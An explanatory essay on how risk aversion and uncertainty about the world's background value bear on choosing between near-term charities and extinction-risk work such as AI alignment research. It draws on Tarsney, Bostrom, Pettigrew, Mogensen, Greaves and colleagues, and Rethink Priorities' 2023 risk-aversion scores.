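# What background uncertainty means for prioritizing AI and extinction risk

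## The choice between safe near-term work and extinction-risk work

Donors who try to do as much good as possible have to compare projects whose results differ greatly in certainty. Some projects help people now, at a cost that evaluators can estimate. *In defence of fanaticism* (Wilkinson 2022) cites a 2019 estimate by the charity evaluator GiveWell that giving about $3,710 to the Against Malaria Foundation, which distributes bednets, prevents the death of one young child. Other projects try to lower the chance of a disaster that would end human civilization. One example is AI alignment research, which aims to make AI systems reliably do what their developers intend. A grant for such research could matter enormously, but it will most likely make no difference to whether the disaster happens.

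Some funders make this comparison routinely. Rethink Priorities, an organization that studies how to prioritize between causes, runs a fund that divides donors' money among global health, animal welfare and global catastrophic risks. Its staff list attitudes to risk among the uncertainties they modeled.

The disasters at issue are existential catastrophes. Bostrom's *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013) defines an existential risk as one that threatens the early extinction of Earth-originating intelligent life or the permanent and drastic loss of its potential for a good future. People could therefore survive an existential catastrophe, for instance if humanity stagnated permanently. Greaves's *Concepts of existential catastrophe* lists nuclear weapons, synthetic biology and advanced AI as sources of such risk.

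*Exceeding Expectations* (Tarsney 2020) gives a stylized version of the funder's choice, in which one budget can either save 100 lives for certain or lower the probability of an existential catastrophe by one in a billion. Many people would save the 100 lives and give caution as their reason. Some philosophers and economists now argue that this reason is much weaker than it looks for a funder who cares about the total value of the world, because nobody knows how much value the rest of the world contains.

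### Expected value and risk aversion

Suppose that option A has a 99% chance of saving 10 people, option B has a 1% chance of saving 1,200 people, and each otherwise saves nobody. The expected value of an option is the sum of its possible values, each multiplied by its probability. A's expected value is 0.99 × 10 = 9.9 lives, and B's is 0.01 × 1,200 = 12 lives.

A risk-neutral funder ranks options by expected value alone and so chooses B. A risk-averse funder will give up some expected value to reduce risk, and may well choose A, because choosing B means a 99% chance that ten people die whom A would almost certainly have saved.

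The risk-averse funder's preference is consistent with expected utility theory, the standard theory of rational choice. The theory assigns each outcome a number, its utility, and ranks options by the probability-weighted sum of utilities. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* explains, utility can be any increasing function of value, so it need not double when the value doubles. If a funder's utility is the square root of the number of lives the donation saves, option A scores 0.99 × √10, or about 3.1, and option B scores 0.01 × √1,200, or about 0.35, so the funder strongly prefers the safe option.

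Utility functions can be far more cautious than a square root. Tarsney points out that the usual axioms do not require someone to prefer a 50% chance of saving 1,000 lives to a 51% chance of saving 10. He finds this much too permissive, and most readers will probably agree. He also reports a general consensus that the traditional long-run argument for risk neutrality fails. That argument holds that a person who maximizes expected value almost certainly comes out ahead over an endless series of independent gambles, but no funder faces an endless series.

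Buchak (2023) argues in *How Should Risk and Ambiguity Affect Our Charitable Giving?* that risk aversion can give a donor good reason to split a gift between several charities, where a risk-neutral donor would give everything to the most promising one.

### Astronomical stakes

In the example with 10 and 1,200 people, the two expected values were close. For extinction risk, they may be far apart, because a catastrophe would also prevent every later life.

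Bostrom begins with a deliberately low estimate of what humanity could lose. If the Earth stays habitable for another billion years and supports a billion people at a time, about 10^16 more people could live lives of normal length. Lowering the probability of existential catastrophe by a millionth of a percentage point (10^-8) is then worth 100 million lives in expectation.

Bostrom's larger estimate, 10^52 lives, allows for settlement of space and for minds that run on computers. He gives this figure only a 1% chance of being correct, which leaves 10^50 expected lives. He then considers reducing the risk by a billionth of a billionth of a percentage point, or 10^-20, which would be worth 10^30 expected lives. The paper prints a smaller result, a hundred billion times a billion lives, or 10^20. A forum thread titled *help me understand this expected value calculation* points out that the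 published number is too low by a factor of ten billion. Correcting the error strengthens Bostrom's conclusion.

Even on the low estimate of 10^16 lives, a one-in-a-billion reduction in extinction risk saves ten million lives in expectation, compared with 100 for the funder's safe option.

These sums depend on assumptions about value that Bostrom calls a simplification. He assumes that lives usually have significant positive value, that two similar lives are worth twice as much as one, and that a life counts equally whenever it occurs and whether or not the person already exists. A funder who gives no weight to bringing new people into existence would reach a far smaller number. For those who accept the assumptions, Bostrom proposes maximizing the probability that humanity avoids existential catastrophe, as a rule of thumb rather than an absolute rule.

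### Why many people resist the long shot

Wilkinson describes a donor who can spend $2,000 on bednets, which would certainly save one life, or on speculative research into computing with positronium, an exotic form of matter. The research has a minute chance of eventually making infinitely many blissful lives possible. Someone who maximizes expected value must fund it even if its chance of success is 1 in 10^100, although doing so will almost certainly let a person die for nothing. Philosophers call such verdicts fanatical. The same verdict follows if the number of possible lives is finite but large enough.

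Wilkinson finds this objection somewhat compelling but still defends fanaticism. He replies, in part, that people handle small probabilities badly. In one experiment he cites, jurors were as likely to convict on fingerprint evidence with a false-positive rate of 1 in 100 as on evidence with a rate of 1 in a million. This is a fair reason to distrust a gut reaction to "one in a billion", but it does not show that the long shot is the right choice.

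Rejecting fanaticism also has consequences that are hard to accept. In *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, Beckstead and Thomas (2023) imagine a dying person who holds a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives ten years with probability 0.999, then for one that gives a hundred years with a probability 0.1% lower again, and so on. Each trade looks excellent, but after 50,000 of them the person holds a ticket for 10^50,000 years that has less than one chance in 10^21 of working. Someone who accepts every trade has given up a certain year of life for practically nothing. Avoiding that result requires either refusing one of the trades, which means turning down a vast gain to avoid a trivial increase in risk, or denying that the last ticket must be better than the first if each ticket is better than the one before it.

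The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes problems with the usual ways to avoid this conclusion. A funder could ignore all probabilities below some cutoff, but any cutoff looks arbitrary, and many ignored risks can add up to a large one. The funder could instead cap the utility that lives can add, but it is hard to see why saving one person should count for less because other people are already safe.

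Tarsney's intuition is that a person may either take or decline an extreme long shot. He wants a principle that requires maximizing expected value in ordinary cases but leaves it optional in extreme ones, and he proposes stochastic dominance as a candidate.

### Stochastic dominance

One option stochastically dominates another if, for every level of value, it gives at least as good a chance of reaching that level, and for some level a better chance. Tarsney illustrates this with two tickets on a fair coin flip. The Heads ticket pays $1 if the coin lands heads, the Tails ticket pays $2 if it lands tails, and each pays nothing otherwise.

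| Chance of winning at least | Heads ticket | Tails ticket |
|---|---|---|
| $0 | 100% | 100% |
| $1 | 50% | 50% |
| $2 | 0% | 50% |

Both tickets win on one of two equally likely sides of the coin, but the Tails ticket has the bigger prize. It pays nothing on heads, so the Heads ticket does better if the coin lands that way. Still, the Tails ticket is at least as good in every row of the table and better in the last, so a person who cares only about the money has no reason to take the Heads ticket, however cautious that person is.

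This is why nearly everyone in decision theory accepts that choosing a dominated option is irrational. *Background risk and small-stakes risk aversion* (2020) notes that, within expected utility theory, respecting dominance just means preferring more to less. The best-known rival theories, which let people give extra weight to bad outcomes, also respect dominance.

Because dominance is a weak requirement, it usually doesn't settle the choices people find hard. Option A is more likely than option B to save at least 10 people (99% against 1%), but only B has any chance (1%) of saving at least 1,200. Neither dominates, so a funder can choose either without breaking the rule. The same is true of a choice between saving 100 lives for certain and reducing existential risk by one in a billion, as long as the funder considers only what the money itself achieves.

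### The value that the funder does not control

A person choosing a pension fund may care only about their total wealth at retirement, which is the value of the fund plus the value of everything else they will own by then. Both amounts are uncertain. Tarsney divides the value of the world in the same way, into the value the present choice adds and background value, which is all the value the choice does not affect. Background value includes every life already lived, human and animal, and any lives on distant planets.

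Background uncertainty is uncertainty about how much of this value there is. Tarsney measures it in life equivalents, where one life equivalent is the value of saving one typical happy human life. He admits that treating the value of this unit as known is somewhat unrealistic. A convenient measure of the spread is the interquartile range (IQR), which is the width of the middle half of the probability distribution. Suppose a funder thinks there is a 25% chance that background value is below 2 billion life equivalents and a 25% chance that it is above 5 billion. The IQR is then 3 billion.

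Background uncertainty can affect the funder's decision even though the background is the same whichever grant the funder makes. It cancels out of the difference between the two expected values, but not out of the probability that the world as a whole reaches a given level of value. Dominance compares these probabilities if the funder cares about the whole world. Tarsney, and independently Pomatto, Strack and Tamuz (2018), in *Stochastic Dominance Under Independent Noise*, proved that suitable background uncertainty can make an option with higher expected value dominant when it was not dominant on its own.

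### The argument in four premises

1. The funder cares about the total value of the world, and always prefers more of it to less.
2. The funder's background uncertainty is large. Its spread is wide compared with what is at stake in the choice, and it has heavy tails, meaning that the probabilities of extreme values fall off no faster than exponentially.
3. Background value is independent of the choice. Neither the option the funder picks nor how well that option turns out gives any information about how much value exists elsewhere.
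4. Choosing a stochastically dominated option is irrational.

The funder should therefore choose nearly as a risk-neutral person would. If the alignment grant has clearly higher expected value than saving the 100 lives, caution about how the world turns out will usually not justify refusing it.

A cautious funder may still choose the slightly worse of two options when they are close in expected value. Extreme long shots are also exempt, because below some probability no payoff is large enough to make the long shot dominant. That threshold depends on the background uncertainty and the size of the certain benefit. Tarsney thinks a one-in-a-billion reduction in existential risk is plausibly above the threshold when the alternative is saving 100 lives for certain. He is much more doubtful about a reduction of 10^-30.

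The four premises also don't establish that the alignment grant has the higher expected value. A funder who doubts Bostrom's numbers, or doubts that the research lowers the risk at all, can accept all four and still fund bednets.

Premises 1, 2 and 3 are open to more serious doubt than Premise 4, and the argument needs all four, so each has to be tested. Premise 1 comes first because many donors who call themselves cautious worry that their own money will achieve nothing, rather than thinking about the total value of the world.

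## Which kind of risk aversion the funder has

A funder who turns down an extinction-risk grant as "too risky" usually means that the money will probably achieve nothing. Cautious people buy home insurance even though their house will probably never burn down, because the policy would leave them less poor if it did. A funder who thought about extinction in the same way could call the grant the cautious choice.

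A funder can be cautious about different things. World-level risk aversion is caution about how much value the whole world ends up containing, wherever that value is. A funder may instead be cautious about how well humanity's future goes, and give no weight to life on other planets. Difference-making risk aversion is caution about how much good the funder's own action does compared with doing nothing.

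A vast and uncertain background directly affects only world-level risk aversion. Suppose a grant saves 100 lives, and everything else in the world is worth either 2 billion or 5 billion life equivalents. A world-level funder compares totals, so uncertainty about the rest is part of every option. A difference-making funder subtracts what would have happened anyway and gets 100 lives in both cases, so uncertainty about the rest can't change the choice. A funder who cares about humanity's own future leaves out distant planets, which may make up most of the background, but must still count all the human lives that the grant doesn't affect.

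In *On the desire to make a difference*, Greaves, MacAskill and colleagues (2022) describe Evie, a donor with $1,000 to give. She is convinced that preventing extinction has the highest expected value, but her gift has perhaps a one in a trillion trillion chance of preventing it. Many donors in her position choose global health and cite risk aversion. That explanation works only if Evie is averse to risk in the difference she makes. Aversion to risk in the total value of the world could even strengthen the case for preventing a catastrophe, though Greaves and colleagues add that it could also weaken it. They acknowledge that their evidence about how donors think is anecdotal.

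### Three formulas for caution

A gamble with a 50% chance of saving 100 lives and a 50% chance of saving nobody has an expected value of 50 lives. A preference for something safer can be formalized in several ways, and background uncertainty affects them differently.

The oldest is expected utility with a concave utility function, meaning one whose curve flattens as value rises, as the square root does:

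EU = p₁u(x₁) + p₂u(x₂) + … + pₙu(xₙ)

Here x is an outcome, p its probability and u its utility. If u is the square root of x, the gamble scores 0.5 × √100 = 5. Saving 25 people for certain also scores 5, so this funder values the gamble at 25 lives.

The philosopher Lara Buchak's alternative, risk-weighted expected utility, leaves the value of outcomes alone and adjusts the probabilities. Pettigrew (2022), in *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?*, considers it the best-developed way to amend expected utility theory. List the outcomes from worst to best, and let Pₖ be the probability of getting at least outcome xₖ. Then

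REU = u(x₁) + r(P₂)[u(x₂) − u(x₁)] + … + r(Pₙ)[u(xₙ) − u(xₙ₋₁)]

The funder starts from the value of the worst outcome and adds each possible improvement, weighted by r(p), where p is the probability of getting at least that improvement. For a cautious funder, r(p) is lower than p. If r(p) = p² and utility equals lives saved, a 50% chance of saving 100 lives, and otherwise none, is worth 0 + 0.5² × 100 = 25 lives.

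Weighted linear utility gives each outcome a weight w that shrinks as the outcome gets better, and then takes a weighted average:

WLU = [p₁w(x₁)u(x₁) + … + pₙw(xₙ)u(xₙ)] / [p₁w(x₁) + … + pₙw(xₙ)]

Let w(x) = 1/(1 + x/50), so that saving nobody has a weight of 1 and saving 100 people has a weight of 1/3. The gamble is then worth (0.5 × 1/3 × 100) / (0.5 + 0.5 × 1/3), which is again 25 lives.

On this gamble the three funders look identical. They come apart once each of them also counts 10,000 other lives that are safe whatever happens:

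| Formula | Value of the gamble alone | Value with 10,000 other lives certain |
|---|---|---|
| Expected value | 50 | 50 |
| Expected utility, square root | 25 | 49.9 |
| Risk-weighted expected utility | 25 | 25 |
| Weighted linear utility | 25 | 49.8 |

The square-root curve bends sharply near zero but is almost straight between 10,000 and 10,100, so a funder who uses it becomes nearly neutral. The weights in weighted linear utility also vary little over that range, with much the same effect. Risk-weighted expected utility depends on the ranking of outcomes and the gaps between them. Adding 10,000 to every outcome changes neither, so a funder who uses it stays just as cautious. The same is true of some concave utility functions, such as exponential ones. Because a known background leaves these world-level funders as cautious as before, the argument for near-neutrality requires a background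 that is uncertain as well as large.

### A ceiling on the universe or on humanity

Some people think value has a ceiling, so that beyond some point additional happy lives add almost nothing. This is a strong form of concave utility, and its effect depends on what the ceiling applies to.

Forethought's *No Easy Eutopia* (2025), an essay by Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill, takes up the question while asking how hard it would be for humanity to reach a near-best future. One reason to put a ceiling on value comes from comparing two prospects. The first is a guaranteed "common-sense utopia" of a hundred billion free and happy people who stay within the solar system. The second is a 0.001% chance of a near-best future spread across billions of galaxies, with extinction otherwise. If value grows in proportion to the resources a civilization uses well, the second prospect is far better. Many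 people find that conclusion absurd, and a ceiling seems to avoid it.

Moorhouse and MacAskill argue that a ceiling on the value of the whole universe does not solve this problem. The universe is probably so large that it holds a vast number of other civilizations, in which case everything humanity could ever do would change the total by a tiny fraction. A smooth curve is nearly straight over a small enough stretch, so in practice the funder acts as if value had no ceiling. This argument assumes that the curve bends gradually, over amounts comparable with the value of the universe. An exponential curve can have a ceiling and still bend sharply over 100 lives, although someone with such a curve would have to think that the universe is already almost as good as it could be.

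A ceiling on humanity's own contribution works differently, because humanity could get close to it. Moorhouse and MacAskill suppose, for illustration, that common-sense utopia achieves 80% of the value of the best feasible future on a capped view, but only 0.01% on an uncapped one. On the capped view, Bostrom's 10^52 lives would add little to what a good civilization in one solar system already provides. Extinction would still be a terrible loss, but how a grant to prevent it compares with saving 100 lives would depend on how high the ceiling is and how quickly value approaches it.

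Suffering creates problems for views of this kind. If good and bad things each have their own curve, a civilization that fills 10^22 stars and devotes one part in 10^22 of its resources to bad things loses more than half of the achievable value. If the funder instead subtracts bad from good before applying the curve, and there is no comparable limit on how bad things can get, a small chance of a terrible future can outweigh a much larger chance of a wonderful one, and the funder may then prefer extinction. Moorhouse and MacAskill also note that a ceiling on humanity's contribution can lead someone to choose an option that is stochastically dominated in terms of the value of the universe.

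A funder can avoid the background argument's conclusion by adopting such a ceiling, but then has to explain why happy lives elsewhere should not count and accept a view on which extinction may be the better choice.

### Rethink Priorities' 2023 scores

The distinction between caution about the world and caution about one's own difference has large practical effects. Rethink Priorities' *How can risk aversion affect your cause prioritization?*, written by Laura Duffy in 2023, applied several kinds of risk aversion to a set of grant options. They included:

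- the Against Malaria Foundation, and a campaign for road safety laws with about a 24% chance of success;
- corporate campaigns to free hens from cages, stunning of farmed shrimp before slaughter, and a hypothetical project to reduce ammonia in shrimp ponds;
- a "risky" project against existential and other catastrophic risks, which has a high expected value but a low chance of any effect and a real chance of backfiring;
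- a "conservative" project against the same risks, with a lower expected value and a better chance of helping.

Duffy modeled each catastrophe project twice, with benefits lasting 100 to 1,000 years in the near-term version and 10,000 to 100,000 years in the long-term version. Duffy measured impact in disability-adjusted life years (DALYs), where one DALY is a year of healthy life lost to illness or early death, and converted animal suffering to the human scale. That conversion required bold assumptions, such as an average probability of sentience of 40% for shrimp and about 90% for hens.

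The scores below are orders of magnitude per $1,000. A score of 3 means 1,000 units of benefit, and a score of −3 means the project is 1,000 units worse than doing nothing.

| Project | Expected value | Difference-making, REU formula | Difference-making, WLU formula | Difference-making, high ambiguity aversion | World-level, REU formula | World-level, high ambiguity aversion added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
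| Long-term risky catastrophe project | 5.0 | −5.3 | −5.4 | −5.1 | 4.3 | −4.2 |
| Long-term conservative catastrophe project | 4.6 | −3.8 | −3.8 | 4.4 | 3.9 | 3.6 |
| Shrimp, ammonia | 3.2 | 2.1 | 2.2 | 1.8 | 2.7 | 1.9 |
| Near-term risky catastrophe project | 3.2 | −3.3 | −3.3 | −3.1 | 2.3 | −2.2 |
| Hens | 3.1 | 2.8 | 2.6 | 2.8 | 3.1 | 2.8 |
| Near-term conservative catastrophe project | 2.8 | −1.8 | −1.6 | 2.5 | 1.9 | 1.6 |
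| Shrimp, stunning | 1.6 | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.77 | 1.4 | 1.0 |
| Bednets (Against Malaria Foundation) | 1.3 | 1.2 | 1.1 | 1.2 | 1.3 | 1.2 |

The columns use different units, so it is safest to compare projects within a column. Under expected value, the long-term risky project scores about 5,000 times as high as the Against Malaria Foundation. Under world-level caution, it still scores about 1,000 times as high. In all three columns for difference-making caution, it ranks last, with a score far below zero, while the malaria charity's score hardly changes.

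The negative scores come from the chance of backfiring. Under both formulas, a project whose worst result is zero cannot score below zero, no matter how unlikely it is to succeed. A funder who worries only that the money will be wasted would therefore rank the risky project lower without thinking it worse than doing nothing.

The caution that produces these reversals is not extreme. In the column for difference-making with the REU formula, the funder prefers a chance of saving 1,000 people to saving 10 for certain only if that chance is at least 5%, compared with 1% for a risk-neutral funder. Even a funder who needs only 3% would reject all the catastrophe projects.

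Rethink Priorities' *Causes and uncertainty*, the overview of the same research series, says that caution about outcomes makes people more inclined to work against existential risk. Duffy's scores do not support this, because the risky project's lead over the malaria charity shrinks under world-level caution. If the funder is also strongly averse to ambiguity, the project falls behind the charity.

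For the weighted linear scores, Duffy set the background value of the world at zero because estimating it seemed intractable. That choice matters a great deal, since adding 10,000 background lives greatly changed the same formula's result in the small example above. Many of the other inputs were guesses, and the scores, which date from November 2023, are best read as a historical record. Rethink Priorities has kept the general method. When it announced its cross-cause fund, it argued for putting moral weights, risk preferences and empirical estimates into an explicit model.

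### Pettigrew's case for hastening extinction

Duffy listed future suffering as a possible extension of her model. Pettigrew includes it, and world-level caution then gives a startling verdict.

He imagines four futures and measures their value in years of extraordinarily happy human life. The last column applies Buchak's formula with the risk function r(p) = p^1.5.

| Future | Value | Probability | Weight for the cautious funder |
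|---|---|---|---|
| Long and happy | 10^19 | 1 in 100,000 | 0.00000003 |
| Long and mediocre, or shorter and happy | 10^11 | about 99% | 98.5% |
| Extinction within a century | 10^4 | 1 in 100 | 1.5% |
| Long and miserable | −10^19 | 1 in 10 million | 0.00000015 |

The funder can give to a Happy Future Fund, which lowers the probability of extinction by 1 in 100,000, or to a Quiet End Foundation, which painlessly raises it by the same amount. The probability that the Happy Future Fund removes from extinction goes to the other three futures in proportion to how likely they already were, so giving to the fund also makes the miserable future slightly more likely.

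Under expected value this hardly matters, because the happy future is 100 times as likely as the miserable one, and the Happy Future Fund adds about a billion happy years in expectation. But the cautious funder gives the happy future only about a fifth of the miserable future's weight, and so ranks the Happy Future Fund below doing nothing and the Quiet End Foundation above it. On Pettigrew's figures, the order flips at an exponent of about 1.4. Someone with an exponent of 1.5 would value a 50% chance of saving 100 lives at about 35 lives, which is not an unusual degree of caution.

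The ranking held when Pettigrew varied the probability of extinction and the size of the grant's effect, but other changes can reverse it. A funder with an exponent of 1.5 would switch back if art, science and other achievements made the happy future between two and three times as good without making the miserable one worse. The same funder would also switch back fairly easily if both charities could spend some of the money on improving the future that survivors would have. More cautious funders would need larger changes before they switched.

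The result also depends heavily on the shape of the risk function at tiny probabilities. An exponent of 1.5 reduces a 50% chance to 35%, but it cuts a 1 in 100,000 chance by a factor of more than 300. A funder's attitude to coin flips is weak evidence about how much they would discount such a small chance.

Pettigrew does not advise anyone to fund extinction. He expects many readers to treat the conclusion as a reason to reject the assumptions behind it, and he is undecided. His model also leaves out any value outside humanity's future, so it doesn't show what the same funder should do when that value is large and uncertain.

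### Whose attitude to risk should count

So far the argument applies only to risk-averse funders. Pettigrew extends it to everyone with an example. Eight climbers share a rope, and their leader must decide, without consulting them, whether to attempt a dangerous section. Five would go on and three would turn back. Pettigrew thinks she should turn back, because a decision that could seriously harm other people should give extra weight to the more cautious among them. Most people are risk-averse, and future people probably will be too. Even a risk-neutral funder should then choose cautiously on their behalf, which may mean choosing the Quiet End Foundation.

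Mogensen (2024), in *Respect for others' risk attitudes and the long-run future*, replies that respect for other people's attitudes leads somewhere else. He imagines two people, Afryea and Beom-seok, with the same attitude to risk and the same use for money, and a lottery with 100 tickets:

| | Tickets 1–89 | Tickets 90–99 | Ticket 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gamble E | Afryea $1M, Beom-seok $0 | Afryea $5M, Beom-seok $1M | Afryea $0, Beom-seok $1M |
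| Gamble F | Afryea $1M, Beom-seok $0 | Afryea $1M, Beom-seok $5M | Afryea $1M, Beom-seok $0 |

The two gambles pay out the same pair of prizes on every ticket, so total welfare is the same and Pettigrew's method is indifferent between them. Yet each person prefers F for themselves, if they share a common pattern of risk aversion. F gives Afryea a million for certain, and it gives Beom-seok a chance at five million instead of a slightly better chance at one million. Someone who chose E could hardly claim to respect their attitudes to risk. Respecting those attitudes seems to require working out how good the gamble is for each person and then combining the results, whereas Pettigrew adds up welfare first and applies risk aversion afterwards.

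Mogensen's method doesn't work when the choice affects who will exist. A person who exists in only some of the possible futures has no level of welfare in the others, so we can't determine how good the gamble is for that person. Counting only people who are certain to exist avoids the problem but leaves out nearly everyone in the far future. Mogensen also tests a rule that evaluates each possible population separately and then combines the results. In his example, one gamble scores 6.67 under this rule, while an otherwise identical gamble that might add a person whose life is worth living scores 4.56.

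Pettigrew answered in 2023 that the funder needs to justify the choice of risk function to the people affected, but not the final decision. Mogensen responds that this duty must then come from an ideal of respect for persons rather than the aim of producing the best outcome. Funders who care only about outcomes have no reason to accept this duty.

This seems to me a good reply to the claim that everyone should choose as cautiously as future people would.

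 It leaves untouched the funder who is personally cautious about the value of the world, for whom Pettigrew's table is still a problem.

### The case for and against difference-making caution

A funder who is risk-averse about the difference they make can avoid Pettigrew's conclusion about as easily as the background argument, by buying bednets. Greaves and colleagues think the drawbacks of this kind of risk aversion are too great for anyone who wants to make the world better.

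Their main example uses a fair coin. The numbers show how good the world will be:

| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 10 | 0 |
| Option A | 20 | 10 |
| Option B | 10 | 39 |

Option A improves the world by 10 however the coin lands. Option B achieves nothing on heads and improves the world by 39 on tails. A donor whose utility is the square root of the difference made chooses A, because its expected utility is √10, or about 3.16, while B's is half of √39, or about 3.12. But suppose the world's value without the donation would be 10 on heads and 0 on tails. Then A gives an even chance of a world worth 10 or 20, and B an even chance of one worth 10 or 39. B stochastically dominates A, yet the donor rejects it to be sure of having helped.

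A cautious donor of this kind violates dominance when outcomes are measured by the value of the world, but not when they are measured by the donor's own contribution. Greaves and colleagues conclude that the donor's preference cannot be purely benevolent, because benevolence is concern for how good the world is.

Their other main objection involves two donors, Rio and Renzo. Each can choose either a safe project that saves two lives but does harm equivalent to, say, 0.9 of a life, or a risky project that saves either four lives or none. The risky projects are perfectly anticorrelated, so if both donors choose them, exactly one succeeds. With square-root utility, each donor prefers the safe project, and together they achieve a net 4 − 1.8 = 2.2 lives saved. If both had chosen the risky projects, they would have saved four lives for certain.

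Benevolent people can also fail to coordinate because they have false beliefs about each other or cannot communicate. Greaves and colleagues reply that neither problem affects Rio and Renzo, whose failure comes only from their preferences, but concede that the argument is not conclusive. Two people with different degrees of world-level risk aversion can also reach a result that is certainly worse than one they could have reached together, so world-level risk aversion does not entirely avoid the problem.

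Aversion to ambiguity about the difference one makes is slightly better, because it need not violate dominance, but it can produce the same collective failure. Suppose two donors bet on opposite colors of ball, and each chooses between an urn with known proportions and an urn with unknown proportions, where a win saves slightly more lives. If both bet on the same urn, exactly one of them wins. Both may choose the known urn because they dislike ambiguity, although together they would certainly have saved more lives if both had chosen the unknown one.

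The most natural defense of difference-making donors is that they want their lives to be meaningful. Someone who pays for bednets and saves children has done something significant, while someone who funds extinction research that changes nothing may feel that the sacrifice was for nothing. Greaves and colleagues find this understandable but doubt that it is coherent for donors who seek meaning through benevolence, since a truly benevolent donor would choose differently.

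That reply doesn't work against donors who openly want something besides a better world. They may want to have helped someone, or may think that compassion or justice gives the global poor a stronger claim. Greaves and colleagues allow for such reasons and stop short of calling difference-making preferences immoral. Such donors reject the premise that only the total value of the world matters, so the background argument doesn't apply to them. This defense is harder to make for a foundation, whose money is meant to help its beneficiaries, not to give its staff meaningful lives.

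### Verdicts before counting the background

| What the funder cares about | Verdict with background value left out |
|---|---|
| Expected value alone | The extinction-risk grant, if its expected value is higher |
| Risk in the total value of the world | The extinction-risk grant in Duffy's model, unless strong ambiguity aversion rules out a risky project; hastening extinction in Pettigrew's model, once the exponent passes about 1.4 |
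| Risk in humanity's own future, with a low ceiling on its value | Depends on the height of the ceiling; may favor extinction if there is no comparable limit on how bad the future can be |
| Risk in the funder's own difference | Bednets or hen campaigns; every catastrophe project in Duffy's table scores below zero |
| Ambiguity in the funder's own difference | Conservative catastrophe projects remain strong; risky ones score below zero when the aversion is high |

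## How uncertainty about the rest of the world pushes choices toward expected value

Adding the background value to every option can make a world-level funder less cautious in two ways. The first depends on the shape of the funder's utility function, and works even if the funder knows exactly how much background value there is. The second works for almost any attitude to risk, but only if the background value is uncertain.

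### Why a gentle curve is nearly straight

Take the earlier choice between option A, a 99% chance of saving 10 people, and option B, a 1% chance of saving 1,200. Suppose the funder's utility is the logarithm of the number of lives in the world, so that going from 100 lives to 200 counts as much as going from 1 million to 2 million. The table shows how many lives the funder would accept saving for certain in place of each option.

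| Other lives in the world | Value of A | Value of B | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 9.9 | 2.6 | A |
| 1,000,000 | 9.9 | 12.0 | B |

When there are only 100 other people, saving 1,200 would make the population 13 times as large, and the curve flattens a lot over that range. With a million others, saving 1,200 would increase the population by only 0.12%, and the curve is almost straight over such a small increase. The funder switches from A to B when there are about 2,600 other people.

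Economists call the general result the Arrow-Pratt approximation. *Stochastic Dominance Under Independent Noise* explains that if every payoff in a gamble shrinks by some factor, the expected value shrinks by the same factor, but the discount for risk shrinks by the square of that factor. Someone with a smooth utility function is therefore almost risk-neutral about small enough gambles.

It is surprisingly hard to resist this push toward expected value with a concave utility function. *Background risk and small-stakes risk aversion* cites a calculation by the economist Matthew Rabin about a person with such a function who turns down an even chance of losing $100 or winning $110 at any level of wealth below $300,000. At wealth below $290,000, that person must also turn down an even chance of losing $2,000 or winning $12 million. Similarly, a funder who refuses slightly favorable gambles over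 a few lives, however many lives the world already contains, will have to refuse some extremely favorable gambles over more lives.

The approximation doesn't cover funders who use an exponential utility function or Lara Buchak's risk-weighted formula. A logarithm is also undefined when the world's total value is negative, which is possible if suffering outweighs happiness.

Most importantly for extinction risk, the approximation fails when the prize is larger than the background. Suppose the world contains a million other lives, and a grant has a one-in-a-million chance of saving 10 billion. Its expected value is 10,000 lives, but the funder with logarithmic utility values it the same as saving about 9 lives for certain, and so would rather save 10 for certain.

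### How a wide background makes a gamble dominant

Tarsney starts with a choice between doing nothing and taking a gamble with a 50% chance of saving two lives and a 50% chance of causing one death. He sets aside any special objection to causing a death. The gamble has an expected value of half a life, but neither option dominates the other when the funder considers only these payoffs, because doing nothing is certain to avoid a loss and only the gamble can produce a gain.

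Now add an uncertain background. Pick any level of total value, such as a million life equivalents, and consider how the gamble changes the chance that the world reaches it. The outcome of the gamble matters only if the background is already very close to a million:

- If the background falls short by two lives or less, winning the gamble lifts the world to the level.
- If the background is at the level or less than one life above it, losing the gamble drops the world below it.

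Winning and losing are equally likely, so the gamble improves the odds of reaching a million if the background is more likely to lie in the two-life strip just below a million than in the one-life strip just above. If the funder's uncertainty is wide, neighboring strips of the same width are almost equally likely, so a strip twice as wide is almost twice as likely. The same reasoning applies at every other level, which makes the gamble dominant.

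This could fail where the probability rises so steeply that the narrow strip above the level is more likely than the wide one below it. According to Tarsney, this can't happen if the probability density (the height of the probability curve) never changes by more than a factor of two over a distance of three lives.

His numerical examples use a Laplace distribution, which peaks at its center and falls off exponentially on both sides. He puts 95% of the probability within 500 lives of the center, so the density changes by less than 2% over three lives. The location of the center doesn't affect dominance.

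| Total value of the world at least | Do nothing | Take the gamble |
|---|---|---|
| 500 lives below the center | 97.500% | 97.507% |
| The center | 50.000% | 50.148% |
| 500 lives above the center | 2.500% | 2.508% |

The improvements are tiny because only a few lives are at stake. But the gamble has better odds than doing nothing of reaching any given level of value, so even a cautious funder can't say that doing nothing is safer at some level. Tarsney chose a background far narrower than he thinks anyone's uncertainty about the world should be, to show how little uncertainty the result requires.

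### Tarsney's two theorems

Tarsney generalizes the example to any two options with finitely many possible payoffs. Call them O and P, and let

Δ(x) = Pr(O ≥ x) − Pr(P ≥ x)

Δ(x) is how much more likely O is than P to yield a payoff of at least x, leaving out the background. Let Δ⁺ be the positive part of Δ (zero wherever Δ is negative), and let Δ⁻ be the size of the negative part. The area under Δ⁺ is O's expected advantage, and the area under Δ⁻ is its expected disadvantage. The difference between the two areas is the difference in expected value.

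In the gamble with two lives to gain and one to lose, Δ is +0.5 over a range of two lives and −0.5 over a range of one life. The advantage is 0.5 × 2 = 1, and the disadvantage is 0.5 × 1 = 0.5. The difference between them is the half a life calculated above.

Let b be the density of the background, and let "rate" be the largest ratio between two values of b at points no farther apart than the best and worst payoffs. The sufficiency theorem is:

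If ∫Δ⁺(x)dx / ∫Δ⁻(x)dx > rate, then O stochastically dominates P.

O dominates if the ratio of its expected advantage to its expected disadvantage is greater than the largest factor by which the background density changes over the range of the payoffs. For the gamble, the ratio is 2 and the range is three lives, so O dominates if the density changes by less than a factor of two over three lives, the same condition as before.

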